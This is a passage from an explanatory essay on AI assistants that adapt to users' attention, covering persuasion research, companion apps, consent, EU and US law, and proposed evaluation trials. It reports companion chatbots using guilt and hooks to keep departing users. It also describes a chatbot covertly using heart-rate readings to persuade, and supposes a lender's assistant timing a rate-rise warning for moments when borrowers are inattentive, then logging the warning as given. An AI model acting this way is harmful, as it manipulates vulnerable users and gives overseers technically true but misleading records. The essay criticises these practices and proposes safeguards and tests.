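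However, when Buller combined 38 studies in a 1986 meta-analysis, distractions unrelated to the speaker generally reduced persuasion, because people took in less of the message. The overall effect was moderate at best. Buller found little support for the idea that distraction works by preventing counterarguments, but thought the studies might not have measured counterarguing well enough to test it fairly.

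These findings conflict less than they seem to. If distraction helps weak arguments and hurts strong ones, an average across studies will depend on which kind of argument the studies mostly used. The amount of distraction matters too. Someone who misses an offer can't accept it, so a lapse in attention would help a seller only if the listener heard the offer but didn't think to question it. None of the detectors described earlier has been shown to identify that state.

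Some salespeople nevertheless believe that distracting customers helps sales. Stiff and Mongeau (2016), in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, describe a student who went shopping for a waterbed in the 1970s. Just as the salesperson invited questions, a colleague came over and told a tasteless joke. Former salespeople later told the student that such interruptions were a planned part of the pitch, and most of them thought they worked. An attention-adaptive assistant could wait for the customer's mind to wander instead of interrupting.

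A wandering mind may not work like these distractions, though. The students watching for an X had a second task, while a bored borrower may have stopped caring about the explanation. Boredom might lead the borrower to accept a recommendation without thinking, or just as easily to end the conversation.

### Speaking speed

An assistant that controls its own pace can make scrutiny harder without waiting for the listener's attention to lapse. Early research suggested that fast talkers were more convincing. In 1976, Norman Miller and colleagues played people a speech about the dangers of coffee. It was more persuasive at 195 words a minute than at 102, and the faster speaker seemed more credible. But 102 words a minute is very slow, so much of the difference may have come from the slow speaker sounding unsure.

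In 1991, Stephen Smith and David Shaffer found a more complicated pattern, as PsyBlog's *Speaking Faster Can Make You More Persuasive* recounts. They tried to persuade some students that the legal drinking age should stay at 21, which the students didn't want to hear, and others that it shouldn't. Fast speech was the most persuasive speed for the unwelcome message and the least persuasive for the welcome one. It gives listeners less time to think of objections or of reasons to agree.

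In a 1995 experiment, Smith and Shaffer compared speech at 180 and 220 words a minute, using both strong and weak arguments. The faster speech reduced the difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments, even when the topic was highly relevant to the listeners. It made the message more persuasive overall only when the topic was moderately relevant. A loan is highly relevant to the borrower, so rushing the explanation might leave them less able to tell good reasons from bad ones without making them more willing to sign.

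The most thorough evidence comes from *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages* by Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), who changed the speed of one woman's recorded voice without altering its pitch. In their first experiment, 332 students heard strong or weak arguments for cutting the tuition fees of students who worked part-time for their university.

| Words a minute | Thoughts that were relevant to the message | Effect of argument strength on attitudes (partial η²) |
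|---|---|---|
| 113 | 56.4% | 0.03 |
| 148 | 76.4% | 0.15 |
| 192 | 81.4% | 0.10 |
| 197 | 75.0% | 0.06 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in attitudes associated with argument strength, after setting aside what other factors explain. Students distinguished strong arguments from weak ones best at 148 words a minute and worst at 113. The difference in results between 192 and 197 words a minute is probably mostly noise, since few people would notice five extra words.

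Guyer and colleagues then pooled six experiments with 3,958 people. Scrutiny rose and then fell as speech got faster (p = 0.031), apparently because people felt less able to follow fast speech. Not every individual experiment showed this pattern. Contrary to the elaboration likelihood model, people who reported more motivation to follow the message were slightly worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

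This need not conflict with the finding that students could watch recorded lectures at double speed with little loss of comprehension, because those students had to remember what the lecturer said, not decide whether to believe it. After a fast explanation, a borrower could perhaps repeat every term of a loan without having had time to notice that one of them was bad. Very slow speech can also weaken scrutiny, so an assistant that slowed down whenever it detected inattention could make the problem worse.

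### What researchers have replicated

According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who enjoy thinking should distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) tested this with 2,365 people in *Many Labs 3*. Strong arguments were more convincing than weak ones, but people who enjoyed thinking weren't reliably better at telling them apart.

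Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu suspected that the procedure was at fault and found the predicted effect after revising it. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports a replication of their study at nine sites with 1,219 people. The effect appeared again but was much smaller (f² = 0.025), accounting for 2% to 3% of the variation that other factors did not explain.

These replications didn't involve distraction, so they support the theory behind the distraction experiments rather than the experiments themselves. The most dependable result on speaking speed is that moderately fast speakers sound more confident than slow ones. Speaking speed also seems to have a real but small effect on scrutiny, and there is no general rule that talking fast persuades people.

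### How AI models persuade

AI models can already change people's minds without monitoring their attention. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and over a third of the conversations' immediate effect remained a month later.

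Giving people facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than ten under the other strategies. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

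It is not clear why dense information persuades people. They may have weighed the evidence and found it convincing, which would satisfy Premise 5. Or they may have taken the number of claims as a sign of expertise, since nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes. Petty and Cacioppo found in 1984 that people with little at stake were swayed by the number of arguments even when the arguments were weak. An assistant that added facts whenever a listener's attention drifted could therefore seem informative while persuading by the number of facts rather than their strength.

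Personalisation made much less difference, adding 0.43 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and political views. They also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change someone's mind most, much as Chai did to lengthen conversations. This added 2.32 points to the persuasiveness of two openly available models, but less to that of commercial ones.

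Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) seem at first to have found something different. They had 900 Americans debate a person or GPT-4, and sometimes gave the opponent basic information such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. Participants had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after debating a GPT-4 that had this information than after debating a person. If human opponents won over one participant in three, GPT-4 with this information would win over about 48%.

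*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the 81.2% as the effect of personalisation, but Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4, given personal information, with human debaters who had none. The figure therefore combines the effect of the information with the effect of debating GPT-4 rather than a person. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over people was smaller and not statistically reliable, so the information may well have helped, but by less than 81.2%.

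Newer studies haven't settled how much personalisation helps. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews the conflicting results and suggests that they may depend on how researchers used the information about each person. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), AI-written appeals for donations outperformed human-written ones. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than both. If an attention detector is wrong about its user, an assistant that relies on it could therefore be less persuasive than one without a detector.

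AI's general persuasiveness is less in doubt. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat even elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. As in most of this research, the conversations were in writing, so people could reread a claim they doubted and answer in their own time. Stiff and Mongeau cite an experiment in which people understood a difficult message better in writing than on audio or video. Listeners have fewer chances to stop and think than readers do, so these studies may underestimate how much pace matters for a voice assistant.

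### Saying goodbye

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, provide evidence that timing can matter. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when users tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for a while and then saying goodbye. The apps responded to about 40% of these farewells with one of six manipulative tactics.

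Some apps made the user feel guilty for leaving or implied that the chatbot would suffer. Others asked questions that put pressure on the user to reply, ignored the goodbye, or described the character physically holding the user back. Some used hooks, such as mentioning a photograph and asking if the user wanted to see it. One app, designed for mental wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so companion apps don't have to behave this way.

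De Freitas and colleagues then tested such farewells on about 3,300 American adults. Compared with an ordinary farewell, the most effective ones increased activity after the goodbye up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Many found the tactics manipulative, and the more coercive or needy ones made people more inclined to stop using the app.

People normally do very little after saying goodbye, so even a short extra exchange can increase it by a factor of 14. The study measured whether people stayed, not whether their beliefs changed. Still, it shows that a few well-timed words can delay someone who has already decided to go.

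The apps needed no sensor to detect a goodbye, because users say it deliberately. An attention-adaptive assistant might notice restlessness earlier and use a hook before the user had decided to leave. This would probably be harder to recognise as manipulation, because the assistant wouldn't be ignoring a goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test such early hooks, which might merely irritate users if the assistant mistook their behaviour for restlessness.

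### Live signals from the body

The closest test of live signals in AI persuasion is *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size, and each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against opinions the participants had chosen themselves, on subjects such as education and the cost of living.

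In half the conversations, the chatbot received a summary of the readings after each turn, with instructions to infer the participant's state and adjust its tone without mentioning the signals. In the other half, it received neither. Participants wore the same headset throughout and learned only after the second conversation that the chatbot could use their readings.

Before participants were told about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't (p = 0.003). Across all four conversations, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with sensing and 12 of 46 without. After disclosure, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer reliable. But disclosure always came halfway through, so people may have been getting tired of the chatbot by then.

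These are large effects for such a small study, and the readings may not have caused them. Turning sensing off removed both the readings and the chatbot's instructions to infer people's feelings, so the instructions alone could have made it more persuasive. With sensing on, the chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might explain the effects too. Wei and colleagues had checked that the readings and instructions together produced visibly different replies, but not that the chatbot understood anyone's emotions.

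A yoked control, in which the chatbot receives another participant's heart rate, would help here too. If the chatbot were just as persuasive with that data, the live readings would have added nothing.

Participants' remarks about disclosure are also worrying. One who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Although ratings of persuasiveness fell after disclosure, the study found no clear sign that people's opinions became harder to change. Telling users that an assistant reads their bodily signals may lower their opinion of it without helping them resist its influence.

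### Timing claims to attention

Wei and colleagues' chatbot adjusted its tone but not the timing of its claims. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI system can persuade people by saving weak arguments or offers for moments when live signals show a lapse in attention. The idea that it could is an inference from the distraction experiments, whose mixed results leave it uncertain whether this timing would make people more or less likely to be persuaded.

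The formula for the yoked control shows what would be at stake. Suppose borrowers accept a poor offer 10% of the time when they are attentive and 15% of the time when their minds are wandering. The illustrative detector from the discussion of false alarms is right in 48% of its alarms, when minds wander 25% of the time. Making the offer after an alarm instead of at random would raise acceptance by

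(0.48 − 0.25) × (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.0115

or just over one percentage point. No borrower would notice, but in a million conversations it would mean about 11,500 more people accepting a poor offer. If inattentive borrowers accept the offer only 5% of the time, perhaps because they don't hear it, the same timing would *lose* the lender 11,500 acceptances.

A lender wouldn't need to know in advance which assumption was right, because an assistant rewarded for signed loans could learn from the attention readings which timing worked. Hackenburg and colleagues' model for picking replies learned similarly from the text of conversations, without anyone specifying which arguments it should select.

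Warnings are a more serious worry than offers, because the evidence that people remember less of what they read or hear while their minds wander is better than the evidence that distraction makes them easier to persuade. A lender that wanted borrowers to miss the warning about rate rises could have the assistant give it when their attention seemed to lapse, then truthfully record that it had given the warning.

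A developer could use the same detector to hold the warning back until the borrower seemed to be listening:

| When the assistant gives the warning | Chance that the borrower's mind is wandering |
|---|---|
| At a random moment | 25% |
| Just after an alarm | 48% |
| While the detector is quiet | 12% |

Waiting would halve the chance of bad timing, and exploiting the alarm would nearly double it. Both figures are based on the illustrative detector, and nobody seems to have tested the protective use with live signals either. But the protective use depends less on theory, because the assistant only has to help the borrower hear the warning, without predicting how inattention will affect their choice.

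Even with well-chosen timing, about one borrower in eight would be thinking of something else, so the assistant would still need to check with a question.

If the assistant waits, the borrower may leave before the detector stops registering boredom. When the borrower starts to leave, the assistant should give the warning anyway: "Before you go, your payment could rise when the opening rate ends." This might delay the borrower as effectively as a message a companion app uses to keep someone from leaving, but it tells them something they need to know before they sign.

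## Consent: what a user would have to agree to

Premise 6 is that the user has agreed to let the assistant pace its explanation by reading their boredom and attention. The borrower in the mortgage case turned on the camera only to show the assistant a document. To adapt to their attention as well, the assistant and the company behind it might do four further things:

1. Record the user's face, voice or brain activity.
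2. Infer from the recording that the user is bored, confused or no longer listening.
3. Change the explanation because of that inference.
4. Keep the recording or the inference, perhaps to train models or choose advertisements.

People can reasonably accept some uses of boredom and attention readings and refuse others. A student revising for an exam might like to see when their attention seemed to drift, but not want the tutor to change anything. A borrower might welcome a slower explanation but object to the lender keeping a record of which loan terms bored them.

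Researchers have sometimes told people about the recording but not the adaptation. NeuroChat's participants knew about the headband, but Baradari and colleagues didn't tell them that the chatbot adapted to its readings. Guru's testers learned only afterwards that the tutor had been responding to their attention. Researchers have a good reason to withhold this, because people who know about the adaptation may behave differently and spoil the comparison. Researchers can also explain everything at the end of the session. A company selling an assistant doesn't have that reason, and its customers may never get an explanation.

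### Why one click doesn't cover all four

Many apps prompt new users for access to their camera and microphone "to personalise your experience". A user who agrees knows roughly what a video of their face looks like, but not what a model might infer from it. The company could also add boredom detection in a later update. The phone might not display a new permission request, because the existing permission covers access to the camera, not what the app infers from the images.

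"Personalise" could also mean anything from pausing to dropping the warning about rate rises. A borrower can agree to let the assistant skip what they already know, but they can't give informed consent to skipping a warning they don't know exists. The assistant could ask, "The next part is about how your payment could go up. Do you want to skip it?" The borrower would then choose deliberately, and the assistant wouldn't need to guess from their face.

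People may also change their minds as the subject changes. Someone who turned on attention sensing for a history lesson might not want it while discussing their debts.

Later use of attention data needs separate consent because it mostly benefits the company. For example, a record of which remarks regained a borrower's attention would be useful to a lender or an advertiser. If a borrower can get a slower explanation only by accepting that use too, agreeing doesn't show that they wanted both.

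### Asking properly

Attention sensing should be off until the user turns it on, because someone who has never opened the settings hasn't agreed to anything. The best time to ask is when it might help, such as at the start of a long explanation. The assistant could say:

"I can use your camera to guess when you're bored or confused, though I'm often wrong. I might pause or ask you a question, but I won't leave anything out. The video stays on your phone, and I'll delete my guesses when we finish. You can turn this off at any time and I'll keep explaining."

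That takes less than half a minute to say, and it covers recording, inference, the change in behaviour and storage. Using the data for training and using it for advertising would each need a separate question, with "no" as the default. The promises also have to be true, and users can't check that for themselves.

Users may forget that they agreed, so they need a reminder whenever the detector is running. A screen could show "reading your attention", and glasses without a display would need a sound or a spoken reminder. A camera light isn't enough, because it looks the same whether the assistant is reading a mortgage brochure or the user's face.

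The assistant should also let users see and correct what it inferred. It might list "seemed bored during the opening rate", and the user could change this to "was doing the sums". Detectors are often wrong, so many users would have something to correct. It would be better to show the list on request or at the end, because a constant on-screen score would be distracting.

Users should be able to turn sensing off and still get the whole explanation, with ordinary speed controls and scheduled pauses. They would lose only the adaptive pacing. A company would struggle to argue that it must read a customer's face to explain a mortgage, since pauses and questions help people even without sensors.

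If the user's own device processes the video, the company never needs to receive it, but the company may still receive what the assistant infers from it. An assistant that sent the language model an engagement score with every message, as NeuroChat did, could keep all its video on the phone and still leave a record of the user's boredom in the company's conversation logs. Local processing also doesn't prevent manipulation, because an assistant could drop the warning without sending any data off the device.

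### People who haven't agreed or can't refuse

A borrower can't consent for a partner sitting beside them or a child talking in the background. To read only the borrower, the assistant would have to tell their face or voice apart from everyone else's, which might mean collecting more sensitive data. A simpler rule is to stop reading attention whenever the camera detects a second face. Smart glasses make consent harder because people wear them in other people's homes and workplaces.

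Young children can't weigh up what a company might do with a record of their attention. Parents can decide for them but may want more monitoring than their children would. A child who is old enough to understand "it watches your face to see if you're bored" should be able to turn it off without asking a parent. Children also need a simpler first explanation than adults do.

Students and employees may understand the request and still be unable to refuse. A student who turns sensing off could look as if they have something to hide, and an employee may worry about their next appraisal. An off switch doesn't solve this if a teacher or manager can see who has used it. The school or employer could hide refusals from teachers and managers, keep the readings from everyone but the student or employee, or not use sensing at all.

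### What students think of it

In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 132 Australian university students about systems like these. The students watched six short videos of imagined learning software that offered either an on-screen hint or a visit from a teacher. The first two videos didn't mention sensing, but in the other four, the students learned that the software was tracking their gaze to detect attention or reading their face to detect emotion. They rated their agreement with a series of statements about each system from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

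The on-screen hints are closest to what a private assistant would do:

| Statement about the system with on-screen hints | No sensing mentioned | Sensing disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| It could make learning easier | 3.91 | 2.88 |
| I would control my own pace | 3.59 | 2.58 |
| Being observed would distract me | 2.77 | 3.74 |
| I feel anxious about using it | 2.22 | 3.93 |
| Being observed is uncomfortable | 2.56 | 4.11 |

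Students disliked gaze tracking and face reading about equally. They liked automatic visits from a teacher even less than hints, partly because classmates might notice they were struggling. Some said the software should ask before giving a hint.

Han and colleagues also had the students compare every pair of six possible problems and choose the more worrying one. They most often chose having no say in whether or how the technology was used, followed by having no control over their private information. Both worried them far more than the possibility that the technology wouldn't help them learn.

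The ratings probably exaggerate the effect of disclosure. Students always saw the videos without sensing first, so they could compare the later ones with software that gave the same hints and apparently didn't monitor them. They were also only imagining using the systems, and people sometimes get used to things they expected to hate. But anxiety rose by 1.7 points on a five-point scale, and the order of the videos seems unlikely to explain all of that. A developer can't assume that users who like an assistant's hints would agree to the sensing behind them.

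Han and colleagues recommend asking for consent again at important moments, such as before a difficult task, instead of only once. They also suggest using less intrusive information where possible, such as how long a student takes or how they answer questions.

### Does telling people spoil the effect?

Most of the useful changes would probably still work if people knew about them. A slower explanation gives a confused listener more time whether or not they know why it slowed down. GazeTutor openly called students' attention back, and Danry and colleagues' assistant checked its guesses with readers, and both showed some benefit.

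A hook or a carefully lowered voice may depend more on going unnoticed. But if an influence stops working once people know about it, there is reason to doubt that it worked through their judgement. And the virtual-reality study of persuasion suggested that disclosure may not weaken such influences much.

A stronger objection is that people become self-conscious. One student in Han and colleagues' study expected to have to "act and force myself to look more attentive". Another said they would wear a mask and sunglasses to class. Someone busy trying to look attentive has less attention left for the explanation, and the detector is then measuring how attentive they pretend to be.

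Hiding the sensing would prevent discomfort only until people found out, and they might then distrust every assistant with a camera. Developers could reduce the discomfort by sensing only during long explanations, never showing the readings to anyone else, and using them only to decide when to ask a question. Some people will still dislike being sensed, and the assistant would probably teach them better with the camera off.

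### The European Union's AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has no exception for people who consent, because lawmakers were concerned about the power that schools and employers have over students and workers. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover.

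The Act's examples of emotions include happiness, anger and embarrassment, but not boredom or attention. However, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interprets "emotion" broadly. Under the guidelines, a school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. An employer may not use it to measure employees' boredom unless a lack of concentration would be dangerous, for example when employees work with hazardous chemicals. Even then, the employer can't use the readings to judge employees' performance.

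Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, takes a similar view. Its *Prohibited practices* lists an AI system that monitors students' or teachers' attention as an example of what the Act bans. Courts could still disagree, since attention isn't obviously an emotion and the Commission's guidelines aren't binding.

According to the European Commission, the medical exception can cover systems that help autistic students or make teaching accessible to blind or deaf people, but not systems that monitor students' motivation or general wellbeing.

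The definition of emotion recognition also leaves some kinds of sensing out:

- **Text.** The Act covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about people's bodies or physical behaviour. Inferring frustration from the words someone writes therefore doesn't count, but inferring it from the rhythm of their typing does.
- **Gaze alone.** A university can track where students look during an online exam, as long as it doesn't infer emotions from this.
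- **Fatigue.** The Act treats tiredness as a physical state, not an emotion.

Allowing inferences from text works well for pacing, because the assistant can still learn from the user's answers. The distinction between boredom and fatigue is harder to defend, since both can make someone's mind wander and a camera may not be able to tell them apart. A developer might be tempted to rename its boredom detector a fatigue detector. The Commission warns against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", and would probably object to this too.

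Outside work and education, companies may use emotion recognition, but the Act classifies it as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a smartwatch that infers whether its wearer is sad, curious or bored. The watch counts as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result, so processing everything on the device wouldn't exempt an assistant.

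Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore launch an attention-adaptive assistant before that date and avoid the high-risk rules as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

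Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition outside the banned areas have had to inform everyone exposed to it, which would include the borrower's partner. This duty wasn't postponed. The European Commission has adopted guidelines on it, titled *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a law firm's summary, reports that people must get the notice no later than their first exposure to the system. In a game, the notice could be a pop-up before play starts. Wearables that infer mood also need a notice. A company that fails to inform people can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. This duty covers much less than the four kinds of consent, because it requires the company to tell people about the system but not to ask their permission.

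### The Act's rules on manipulation

The Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It can apply even if the company didn't intend the harm.

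An assistant could break this rule if it learned to skip the warning for borrowers who looked bored, and those borrowers then took out loans they couldn't afford. Using a cliffhanger to keep them listening for another minute almost certainly wouldn't break it, because the harm would be too small. The law therefore permits much of what some philosophers would call manipulation.

A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. That list doesn't include a passing lapse of attention, though the ban might protect a borrower in serious financial difficulty.

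EU law would also help the borrower, because it requires mortgage lenders to give consumers a standard information sheet that warns them if the interest rate can change. The assistant's spoken explanation couldn't legally replace that sheet, but a borrower who thinks the explanation was complete may not read the sheet closely.

### Data protection in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the video of a borrower's face and to the label "bored" if either can be linked to the borrower. It gives extra protection to some sensitive data, including health data and biometric data used to identify a person. The European Commission points out that the AI Act's definition of biometric data doesn't require identification. A camera that reads boredom without recognising anyone can therefore fall under the AI Act's emotion rules without triggering the GDPR's extra protection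 for biometric data.

Readings of boredom and attention could count as health data, which a company usually needs the person's explicit consent or another specific justification to process. Months of readings might suggest that someone has ADHD or Parkinson's disease, and in 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that information can be sensitive even if it reveals something private only indirectly. Brain recordings raise the same issue.

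For less sensitive data, a company can sometimes use it without consent, for example by arguing that its legitimate interest outweighs the effect on the user. If it relies on consent, the GDPR supports most of the design described above. People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. The regulation's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, presume that consent isn't free if people can't agree separately to different uses of their data when separate consent is appropriate. They also say it isn't free if people can't refuse without suffering for it.

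An online service that relies on a child's consent to use their data needs a parent's approval if the child is under 16, though countries can lower that age to 13. People of any age can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop.

These rules may change. As of July 2026, a separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

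### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on reading people's emotions, so protection depends heavily on the state. Illinois has one of the strictest biometric laws, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires companies that collect voiceprints or scans of face geometry to explain why, state how long they will keep them, and get written permission. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Texas also requires notice and consent, but only the state's attorney general can enforce its law.

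These laws are mainly meant to regulate the use of physical traits to identify people. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that data must be capable of identifying someone to count as a biometric identifier under the Illinois act, so the act might not cover a detector that measured only blinks and head movements. The act also exempts financial institutions covered by the main federal law on financial privacy. A borrower in Illinois could therefore have more protection from a technology company's assistant than from the same assistant run by a mortgage lender.

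Several states have passed laws on neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the nervous system. They differ in how much they would protect someone wearing a headset like NeuroChat's:

| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| California | Treats neural data as sensitive and lets people limit some uses of it, but doesn't generally require consent first |
| Colorado | Requires consent, but covers neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, for identification |
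| Connecticut | Has treated neural data as sensitive since July 2026, which generally means that companies need consent |

California's definition of neural data excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so it wouldn't cover an assistant that guessed someone's mental state from a video of their face. Montana has extended its genetic privacy law to brain data.

Laws on companion chatbots deal with a different risk. New York requires AI companions to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires similar disclosure, and also requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An early version of the California bill would also have required companies to take steps against features that encourage more use, but lawmakers removed that part. The California law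 excludes bots used only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover a lender's mortgage assistant.

Federal law generally requires companies to get a parent's permission before an online service directed at children under 13 collects their personal information, including video and voice recordings. Rules that companies had to follow by April 2026 added biometric identifiers, such as face templates, to the information covered. They also require separate permission before a company shares a child's information with others, unless the service depends on sharing it. This requirement comes closer to separate consent for later use than most laws that protect adults.

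### The borrower at home and the pupil at school

Suppose the borrower lives in the EU, and a local school requires its pupils to use the same assistant for economics lessons. The AI Act would treat the two users quite differently:

| What the assistant does | Borrower at home | Pupil at school |
|---|---|---|
| Judges from the user's answers that they are lost | Not emotion recognition | Not emotion recognition |
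| Tracks where the user looks, inferring nothing about how they feel | Not emotion recognition | Not emotion recognition |
| Infers tiredness from the face | Not emotion recognition | Not emotion recognition |
| Infers boredom from the face, voice or typing rhythm | Allowed with notice, and high-risk from December 2027 | Banned |
| Infers attention from gaze | Probably the same as boredom | Banned, on the Commission's interpretation |

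The lender could legally read the borrower's boredom if it gave notice, complied with the GDPR and didn't use the readings to manipulate the borrower. The law might not require it to ask for consent to each of the four things, but Premise 6 would be false unless the lender asked.

Neither the pupil's consent nor their parents' would make a difference. In an example from the European Commission, people can use a language-learning app with emotion recognition on their own, but a school can't require its students to use it. Presumably, a school also couldn't require such an assistant for homework, but a pupil could choose to use one at home. It is less clear whether a teacher could recommend one.

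The school could still use the assistant with boredom and attention detection turned off. The assistant could pause after each point, ask the pupil to explain it, and slow down when the answers were wrong. If the school used the assistant to assess what pupils had learned and steer their lessons accordingly, it could count as high-risk from December 2027, even without a camera.

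## Evaluation: tests that separate help from engagement capture

A lender could give notice, ask for consent and obey the law, and still run an assistant that holds borrowers' attention without helping them understand their loans. Developers can't tell from watching a conversation whether the assistant is helping borrowers or only keeping their attention, so they need experiments, some of which don't exist yet.

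| Evidence | When a developer should produce it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A trial with four arms | Before release | New proposal, built from published designs |
| Content, disclosure, stopping and error tests | Before release and after major updates | New proposals |
| Benchmarks of manipulative design | Before release and after major updates | Published, but only for written conversations |
| Experiments on whether the assistant changes people's decisions | Before release | Published, but mostly without live signals |
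| Follow-up tests with real users | Weeks after they use the assistant | Suggested in published research |

### A trial with four arms

In the trial, people would learn about fixed and adjustable mortgages from one of four versions of the same assistant, assigned at random:

1. Real signals: the assistant adapts to the participant's own attention.
2. Sham signals: it adapts in the same way to another participant's recorded attention, as in a yoked control.
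3. Fixed pace: it pauses and asks questions at sensible places chosen in advance.
4. User-set pace: the participant tells it when to slow down, repeat, skip or stop.

Comparing real with sham signals tests whether the timing matters, and the fixed-pace arm helps explain the result. If the sham arm does worse than the fixed-pace arm, bad timing is probably harmful, and a sensible schedule might avoid that harm without a sensor. The user-set arm matters most to someone deciding whether to turn on the camera. If people learn just as much by asking the assistant to slow down, they have little reason to let it read their faces.

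The camera should run in all four arms, and everyone should get the same explanation of what it might do. Otherwise, discomfort about being recorded would affect only some of the arms. The sham signals should be matched by point in the explanation rather than by elapsed time, because two people's conversations will soon diverge. Participants in the user-set arm will know that they have controls, but the graders need not know who was in which arm.

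The main outcome should be comprehension about a week later, measured with questions participants haven't seen. For example, participants could compare two unfamiliar loan offers and work out how each payment would change if rates rose by two points. Their own ratings are a poor substitute because they can miss a benefit as well as exaggerate one. In the trial by Danry and colleagues, readers recalled more with the gaze-aware assistant but didn't report a larger gain in understanding.

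Researchers should report comprehension and time spent as separate results, and treat extra time as a drawback. Combining them in a single score would let a developer choose the weights, and a small weight on time can change which explanation scores higher. Reporting time also helps explain the results. Mills and colleagues found no reliable difference between their two groups in reading or rereading time, so extra study time probably doesn't explain the adaptive readers' advantage a week later.

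### How many people the trial needs

The number of people in each arm depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

d is the difference measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For d = 0.3, n is about 175.

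| Difference to detect (d) | People per arm | People in four arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 252 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 700 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,572 |

A difference of 0.3 is a reasonable but perhaps optimistic target. In the trial by Mills and colleagues, the differences measured after a delay were only 0.194 for facts and 0.263 for inferences across the whole text.

Most studies of language-model assistants that read live signals have been far smaller. The NeuroChat analysis and the virtual-reality study of persuasion each covered 24 people, and Danry and colleagues' trial covered 36. Danry and colleagues had calculated that they needed 34 people to detect a difference of 0.5, with each person using both assistants. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation, so it takes fewer participants. That design would be hard to use with mortgages and a delayed test, because people would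 take what they learned from the first assistant into their session with the second. A trial with two separate groups of 35 would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of 0.3.

Some participants won't return for the delayed test. In Mills and colleagues' study, 67% of participants at one university came back in person for course credit, and 93% at the other took the test online for a $10 gift card. To get 700 complete results, a developer would need to recruit about 1,050 people at the lower rate or about 750 at the higher one.

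Comparing the real-signal arm with each of the other three takes even more people, about 233 per arm with a standard correction for three comparisons. A developer might instead claim that the assistant saves time without reducing comprehension. A small trial that finds no difference doesn't support that claim, because it could easily have missed a loss. The developer should decide in advance how large a loss in comprehension would matter. Ruling out a loss of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 393 people per arm, if the two versions really are equally good.

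A 700-person trial is expensive for a small company, especially if every participant needs a headset. But webcam trials can run online, and 700 people is a modest number for an assistant that might explain loans to millions.

### The content test

The content test needs no participants. Testers repeatedly ask the assistant to explain the two mortgages, feeding it recorded signals from a bored listener in half the runs and from an attentive one in the other half. The pace can differ between the halves, but the facts, warnings and recommendations should stay the same. In every run, the assistant should explain when the opening rate ends and warn that payments can then rise. It also shouldn't recommend the adjustable loan more often when the listener seems bored.

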